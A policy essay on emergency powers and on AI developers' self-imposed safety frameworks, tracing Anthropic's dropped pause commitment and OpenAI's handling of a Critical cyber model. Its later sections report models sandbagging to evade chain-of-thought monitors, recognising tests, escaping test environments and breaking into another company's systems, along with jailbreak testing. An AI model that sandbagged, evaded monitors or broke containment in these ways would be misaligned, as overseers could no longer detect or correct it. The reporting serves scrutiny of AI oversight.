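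Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency every year by publishing a notice. The act also requires each house of Congress to meet at least every six months to consider a vote on ending it. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional. Since 1985 Congress has needed a resolution that the president can veto, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes takes two-thirds of both houses. Under Ackerman's plan, a president would need an 80% vote in Congress to keep an emergency going after six months.

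For more than four decades, neither house of Congress voted on whether to end a national emergency. In 2019, both voted to end the one President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and Congress failed to override the veto.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and January 2026. Congress ended only one, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. The Preamble puts the number in force at 48, compared with 30 in February 2019 according to the official count that Aftergood (2019) reported in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*. The oldest still in force dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. In September 2026, the president again extended the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as Zhang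 (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, which many members of Congress favor. Renewal has become so routine that one of the Iran emergencies carried on even after a late notice caused it to technically lapse for two months in 2018. But the same law can support much larger measures. Somin (2026) complains in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have too often tried to turn emergency powers into blank checks.

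In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 sanctions law, to put tariffs on most imports. No president had used the law for tariffs before. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not authorize the tariffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) shows that the decision was narrow. The majority considered whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them, but did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency. Trump renewed that emergency a month later.

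The ruling is evidence against the view that courts always defer, although it came about a year after the first tariffs. Lower courts had also ruled against the tariffs but let the government collect them during the appeals. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned that powers granted too loosely "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". A large part of the difficulty is that the president can veto a bill that would take them back.

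After the ruling, Trump turned to a 1974 law that allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days. The government had earlier told an appeals court that this law had no obvious application to trade deficits. The new tariffs would expire on July 24 unless Congress extended them, which looked unlikely before the midterm elections. Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that trade lawyers expected officials to replace them in time under another section of the same law, one without such a short limit. An expiry date restrains a leader much less if the leader can achieve the same result with another power that lasts longer.

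### What the data can and cannot show

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The figure was 75% in the version published in 2021. Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy had a 5% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 59% increase would raise that chance to about 8%, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting decline.

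Lührmann and Rooney discuss Turkey, among other cases. Its government declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016 and kept it in force for two years. In April 2017, during the emergency, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that greatly strengthened the president.

The correlation does not establish that emergency powers caused the erosion. A war or coup attempt can lead to an emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy also has good reason to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this when they compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make it worse.

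Natural disasters offer a somewhat better test, since governments rarely cause earthquakes or storms. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) compared how many people died in disasters of similar severity under different emergency constitutions. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages during an emergency, and basic rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries choose their constitutions, and a country with a weak civil service might both grant its leaders broad powers and respond badly to floods.

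Evidence points against the common argument that leaders will stay within the law if emergency powers give them enough legal room. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them (13%) as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more likely under autocratic governments. In a subset of 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, unlawful declarations were also more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

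The pandemic partly reversed the pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. This may mean that democracies broke their rules more often, or only that they had more rules to break. More permissive emergency provisions were again associated with more unlawful behavior. This gives little support to the idea that loose wording makes leaders obey, though it does not prove that strict wording does.

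### Design features that recur

The cases suggest five features that an emergency power should have. None of them requires anyone to foresee the emergency.

| Feature | What happened without it | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| One body declares the emergency and another uses the powers | Weimar's president did both, with his ministers | The Roman dictatorship before Sulla |
| The powers end on a fixed date | The decree of February 1933 lasted 12 years | South Africa, after 21 days |
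| Each renewal needs wider support | US presidents renew emergencies alone | South Africa, with a majority and then 60% |
| Nobody may amend the constitution in the meantime | Turkey adopted a stronger presidency under emergency rule | Spain |
| An independent body reviews what happened afterward | The US Congress ignored its own duty to review | Canada |

South Africa's constitution comes closest to Ackerman's plan. After 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency for up to three months, and any further extension needs 60% of members. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month. The state of disaster lasted more than two years without a vote in the Assembly to extend it. As with the American tariffs, strict limits on one power encouraged leaders to use another,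 so the limits have to cover every power that could achieve the same result.

Spain's constitution forbids starting an amendment during wartime or a declared emergency. Without such a ban, leaders can use temporary powers to make permanent changes, as Hitler did in March 1933. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a more recent example in India, where emergency measures and a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 ended the special status of Jammu and Kashmir.

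Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after every use. In February 2022 the government invoked the act for nine days to clear truck convoys protesting pandemic restrictions. The judge who led the inquiry concluded a year later, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test. A federal court ruled in January 2024 that it had not. Although the inquiry and the court disagreed, the inquiry brought cabinet ministers and the prime minister to testify in public about their reasons.

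An AI company could copy all five features on paper. Its safety framework could require that someone other than the chief executive declare an exception, that the exception end after a few weeks, that each renewal win a larger board majority, that the framework's text stay frozen during the exception, and that an outside review be published. At the pace METR estimates, the terms would have to be much shorter than a Roman dictator's six months. The freeze may be the most valuable feature, since developers can now amend a threshold instead of invoking an exception to it. But a company has no voters who can remove its leaders and no court of its own to hear an outsider's complaint that they broke the framework. If the directors who should refuse a renewal depend on the chief executive for information or for their seats, they will resemble the official who appointed Sulla more than an early Roman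 consul.

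## Anthropic's commitment to pause, and why the company dropped it

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it. The episode is the fullest test so far of a rule an AI developer imposed on itself. The company published each version of the policy, and people who wrote it, worked under it or relied on it have argued publicly about its value.

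### The promise of 2023

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse.

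Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning and the protections against theft were not ready, training had to stop while staff checked whether the warning was correct. If it was, training could resume only after Anthropic had defined the next level and put its protections in place. If a model had already passed the next level, executives would have to consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

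In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic ruled out using other developers' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. It could imagine substantially loosening the policy only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. But the board could amend the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing agreement from anyone outside the company.

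In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting".

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic made a pause less likely when it rewrote the policy in October 2024. Under the new version, if a model needed level 3 protections that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the model on an isolated network. If interim measures were not enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would still pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the level 3 standard.

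A new footnote also widened the exception for competitors. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, although the company had rejected this kind of excuse thirteen months earlier. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

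Other changes in the same version were stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could automate AI research. It also committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. This rule allowed Anthropic to activate level 3 protections in May 2025 without first establishing that its models were dangerous.

With the new version, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the old one:

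- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- It had replaced some tests of models' autonomy without amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- The tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that. It began tracking the gaps in its testing techniques, but dealt with the other three lapses largely by changing the rules. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, clarified the ambiguous wording and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. It concluded that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. Staff had evidently taken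 the details of the rules seriously enough to check them, and had found that some were poor guides to safety.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. On May 14 it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by all sophisticated insiders, where before it had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic said catastrophic misuse was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. That may be correct, but the company activated the standard that same month, so it lowered the requirement just as it had to meet it.

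Even then, Anthropic introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What the rule achieved

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he nevertheless credits the old rule with one partial success. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) for chemical and biological weapons requests better than they would have without something like the RSP. This improvement depends on classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers prioritized these largely because of the policy.

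Anthropic had to invent the classifiers, and its engineers had to build them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests that the classifiers blocked, and decide which customers could have exemptions. Partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by the leadership helped settle their disagreements, although Karnofsky is unsure whether this goal deserved so much effort.

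Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's large files. But the focus on model theft may have drawn effort away from less glamorous improvements that would protect the company against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the new limits on data.

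Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a pause produced these results. He thinks people worked toward the goals mainly because everyone knew the company had publicly declared them. It's impossible to tell from the history whether he is right, because until 2026 staff faced both the embarrassment of missing a goal and a possible pause. His view also supports the policy he designed, which keeps the public goals and drops the threat.

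The policy also had effects outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (2026) count 11 other companies that have followed, and say the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws make developers publish how they manage severe risks. Karnofsky does not think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause when those safeguards are missing.

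### Standards out of reach

Anthropic never fully defined levels 4 and 5, but people generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it that soon without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged security against the most capable attackers to be "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

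A goal this distant did little to motivate people. Karnofsky writes that the urgency behind the work on level 3 was gone, and that staff could either gamble on long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline would not arrive soon. He compares this to running, where someone trying to beat a personal record will probably run faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

The rule also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company could have been forced to stop, with little benefit to the public in Karnofsky's view. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Karnofsky was arguing for the rule's removal, but his account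 is evidence of an effect that Eggertsson and Kohn could only suspect at the Federal Reserve, where officials who feared a rule's consequence may have misread the data that would trigger it.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic considered the judgment too subjective to rely on alone, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It could take this precaution because the requirement was manageable, but at the higher thresholds, the same caution might have required a pause.

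The evidence on whether Anthropic's models could help someone make biological weapons was unclear. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But a model that passes these tests may still be of little help to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

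This grey zone undermined the plan behind the policy. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead it could say only that it could not rule out a danger. Karnofsky expects companies to remain in that position for a long time, and thinks a company that paused during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm.

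His argument is stronger against pausing as a signal than against pausing as a precaution. If a company cannot tell whether its model is dangerous, pausing may not alarm anyone, but it still avoids the risk of wrongly treating the model as safe. Anthropic had accepted this reasoning in October 2024, when it agreed to treat models that might have crossed a threshold as if they had.

### What replaced the promise

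In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if adequate safeguards are missing | Required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Help with known types of weapons | Level 3 protections | Protections at least as strong, whatever rivals do |
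| Theft by state-backed hackers | Protection expected at the higher thresholds | Protection recommended to the industry |
| Automated AI research | One threshold for entry-level work and another for dramatic acceleration | A single threshold, for dramatic acceleration |
| Public reporting | Summaries of capabilities and safeguards when a model is released | A regular assessment of overall risk, covering some internal models |

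Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the risks the policy covers and dropped a promise to keep studying cyberattacks. Williams and Freund point out that the company gave no explanation.

The new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals the company set for itself. Anthropic planned, for example, to keep central records of its important development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. It also wanted its own testing to find more jailbreaks than hundreds of outside participants had found through its reward program. The company may change its goals, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. By April 2 it had met two, launching a set of experimental security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These were among the easier goals, so meeting them is little evidence of how the company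 will treat a goal that would delay a product.

In its new Risk Reports, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must acknowledge a serious risk from its own models even if competitors' models make the added danger small. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. Outside review is required only if a model meets the threshold for automated research and the public report also leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. Karnofsky explains that the company had little experience with such reviews and that many potential reviewers have ties to its staff. Anthropic was nevertheless already trying these reviews voluntarily.

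Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest than the old assessments because no conclusion in them automatically stops the company. That is plausible, but a report can then describe a serious danger without leading to any action. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, relays a related worry from METR's Chris Painter, who told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

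The April 2026 clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause does not restore the old promise, because a company with no safety framework has the same freedom.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Critics first point to what Anthropic's employees said about the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. In 2023 a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise in bold type.

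Habryka argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He says that in practice, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. If he is right, the company always had discretion over whether to pause, even though it described its commitment as a rule.

People may have acted on that description. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic used the policy to dismiss objections, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that he and other employees had shown poor judgment in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He disputed the point about regulation because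 he saw voluntary commitments as a way to show lawmakers what would work. Karnofsky has said he is surprised by how few specific examples people have given of who promised what and who relied on it.

Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have paused merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and considers dropping it the right decision. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it. But both want Anthropic to lose trust for breaking the promise, because public anger was the only penalty for doing so. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening of the policy as dishonorable. From the critics' point of view, that reaction made the promise binding.

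Karnofsky's main defense is that the policies were never meant to make one company stop alone. He says they were originally meant to get safeguards built, test practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay, supports this account. It argued that voluntary action would not be enough and that such policies would make effective regulation easier. Hubinger says the 2023 reply meant only that Anthropic had drawn clear lines, not that it would never move them. Hubinger adds that the strategy always depended on governments turning the policies into law, and now thinks this is very unlikely.

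Karnofsky also argues that a unilateral pause could do harm. He believes some competitors are close enough behind Anthropic that they would see a pause as an opportunity. It might help them raise money and recruit staff while Anthropic looked deluded. He suggests that a company is more persuasive in calling for everyone to stop when it appears to be winning. He can imagine situations in which a unilateral pause would be right, and has described them in a private document, but he doubts that anyone can define them well enough to promise a pause in advance.

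These arguments justify the new policy better than they show that Anthropic kept the old one. Karnofsky writes that the RSP always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fits the October 2024 footnote, but the first version allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic had specifically declined to let competitors' models lower its standards. Someone who read the policy in 2023 and expected the company to pause had understood it correctly.

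Even the 2024 footnote was narrower than the present policy, because it applied only when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, disliked the new version at first but became more favorable as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use its escape clause, but that would give it a reason to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow.

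Williams and Freund still see a loss in dropping the commitment. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took a danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. If Anthropic instead publishes a report admitting high risk and defending its decision to go ahead, that will probably attract less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Williams and Freund also note that if the problem is one of collective action, by its own reasoning Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

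Williams and Freund's three options leave out possibilities between a full pause and none. They themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have promised a fixed delay after crossing a threshold, which would have been far less burdensome than waiting for security that may be unattainable. It considered defining levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to comply easily, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

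### Which explanation fits the record

Leaders may depart from a plan because they learn something new, others change their behavior, their own values change, or they give in to temptation. Anthropic mostly cites the first two reasons for dropping its commitment to pause.

Between 2023 and 2026, the company learned that thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected, that distant targets distorted its work and that public goals could motivate staff. These lessons explain much of the new policy's design. They are less convincing as the reason for dropping the pause, because the main obstacle was already known. Karnofsky says that when he first promoted these policies, he already thought companies could not protect their models from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting people to "figure something out" if that happened without regulation. He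 also says the unfavorable political climate had been apparent for some time by 2026.

Governments had shown less interest in strict regulation than many had hoped in 2023. But the danger Anthropic described in version 3.0 was that it might pause while less careful developers carried on, and it acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen". The company was responding to what it expected competitors to do, which is a weaker justification than something they had already done.

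There is little sign that Anthropic's leaders had come to care less about safety, though a change in personnel may have mattered. Karnofsky did not work at the company when it made the promise, and even his critics accept that he had long seen such commitments as weaker than many of its employees did. Someone with that view was more likely to see the rewrite as an improvement than a breach. Pollak studied a similar problem, in which later decision-makers have different preferences from those who made the plan.

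Temptation, in Kydland and Prescott's sense, which does not imply bad faith, best explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The promise brought the company recruits and goodwill early on, while a pause would have hurt it only later. When Anthropic dropped the obligation that might have stopped its work, it kept the protections it had already built.

The revisions give some support to this reading. Each of the four revisions up to February 2026 removed or narrowed something that could have forced Anthropic to stop. The company also tightened the policy in places, by accepting the burden of proof in 2024 and adding new thresholds in 2024 and 2025. But those additions required little of the company until a model came close to the higher thresholds, and Anthropic removed the duty to pause before it had found that any model had crossed them.

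The timing supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought its models might cross the higher thresholds within two years. Later that year, the company told prospective shareholders that it might imminently meet its threshold for automated AI research. The old policy was expected to require protection against state-backed hackers for a model at that level. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve that protection in time without something close to a pause.

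## What OpenAI and Anthropic did when models reached their thresholds

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had reached one of the highest thresholds in its safety framework. OpenAI's framework called for a halt in that situation. Anthropic's required a delay only under conditions that depended on competitors, because in February the company had dropped its general commitment to pause.

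### What OpenAI had promised to do at Critical

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development once a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a goal.

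OpenAI could end the halt by its own decision. Once it had specified safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it could continue work without anyone outside the company agreeing that they were sufficient. The framework gives long lists of possible safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the phrase "doesn't really say anything", because a safeguard that sufficiently minimizes the risk is by definition good enough at any level of danger. The review also predicted that OpenAI's leaders would do whatever they wanted, even if the Safety Advisory Group or the board objected.

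The framework did require some action before OpenAI was certain. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical, it had to add extra safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

### From suspicion to classification

On the evening of August 6, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, and continued the work that did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of OpenAI's framework, although the framework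 used the word "halt".

Whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads the rule. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a full set of Critical safeguards in writing, so a selective pause did not comply. On a looser reading, OpenAI had to halt work only once it had formally classified the model as Critical, and any work that met the new requirements already had its safeguards specified. The text allows both readings, and OpenAI itself applied the rule.

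The formal classification came on September 1, when the rule could halt little. OpenAI had already restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. It announced the classification together with its view that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the framework. A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks and begun to tighten its security. The threshold itself does seem to have led to one change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it was already monitoring all training and testing in which its strongest models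 used tools. After August 7, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI made the judgment itself and published part of its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. OpenAI warned that Astra might have learned about some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

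The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts watched for safety but gave Astra no ideas. Working with up to 64 subordinate agents, Astra built an attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

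Outside testing gave less clear-cut results. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The framework's first definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not many, and cited Irregular's results. It chose the more cautious interpretation, which later evidence has supported. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that, with safeguards off, Astra and its successor had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

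### Which safeguards OpenAI accepted, and when it chose them

Most of the safeguards for Astra were stronger versions of measures that OpenAI had listed in 2025 as examples for High models. The company had expected to use these kinds of protection, but had not set in advance how strong they had to be for a Critical model.

| Safeguard | What the April 2025 framework listed for High | What OpenAI did for Astra |
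|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Trained it further; it refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Monitoring for misuse | Automatic detection and blocking, with human review | Added context from earlier activity for high-risk users |
| Monitoring for misalignment | An AI system that supervises the model's actions | Covered all internal use with tools, and extended a similar system to customers |
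| Isolation | Limits on internet access and credentials | Wrote stricter requirements after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Made the model pass alignment tests first, then limited who could use it |
| Access | Advanced abilities for trusted customers | Gave advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first |

With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known flaw, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted security professionals. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, so OpenAI planned to widen access gradually.

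Four outside companies tried to find jailbreaks that would get the model to help with serious cyberattacks without making it much less capable, and none succeeded. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks. The company says it addressed them and kept looking for more.

The approval followed the usual process. Staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside organizations supplied evidence but had no vote.

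### Evidence against the safeguards

OpenAI also published results that weakened its own case. Part of its protection against misalignment depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

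Monitors that also saw the model's actions did better in some tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and hide what it was doing, one of these monitors caught every successful attack. These monitors were much less reliable at detecting deliberate underperformance, where there may be no suspicious action to see. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had not tested whether Astra could do so.

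OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's own good behavior as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer. Astra behaved well in tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, never trying to break into the decoy system, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. But Astra may have been better at recognizing tests, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In a separate simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original work on which OpenAI based the simulation.

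These results show how much the phrase "sufficiently minimize" left to the judgment of the people applying it. Another group with the same report could reasonably have asked for a better monitor before release, and that decision would have been equally consistent with the framework. The results do not show that Astra was too dangerous to release, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting them.

Critics focused on OpenAI's record of containing its models. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the announcement, though safeguards had been deliberately lowered. OpenAI was therefore relying on isolation soon after it had failed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the companies as having switched roles,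 since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious one. Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety had not changed.

OpenAI had also faced an earlier dispute over whether it followed its own framework. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking its safety commitments when it released a new coding model. The 2025 reviewer had already found it unclear when the framework required safeguards against misalignment in models with High cyber capability. Such loose wording makes it hard for outsiders to prove that a company broke its rules.

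### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's case involved the pace of its own research. The company reaches its threshold for automated AI research if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the overall pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

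*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the policy applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" such a doubling. The word "expect" matters because most measures of progress lag behind the work they measure. When a finished model scores unusually well, the research that improved it is already months old. A company that waited for several such scores before acting would be applying its rule to progress made months earlier.

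METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had raised a related problem with Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. It also cited its own work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys like the one Anthropic used.

### A speed-up of 1.97

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a 186-page document revealing a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's strongest known model. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research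 significantly, but by less than a factor of two.

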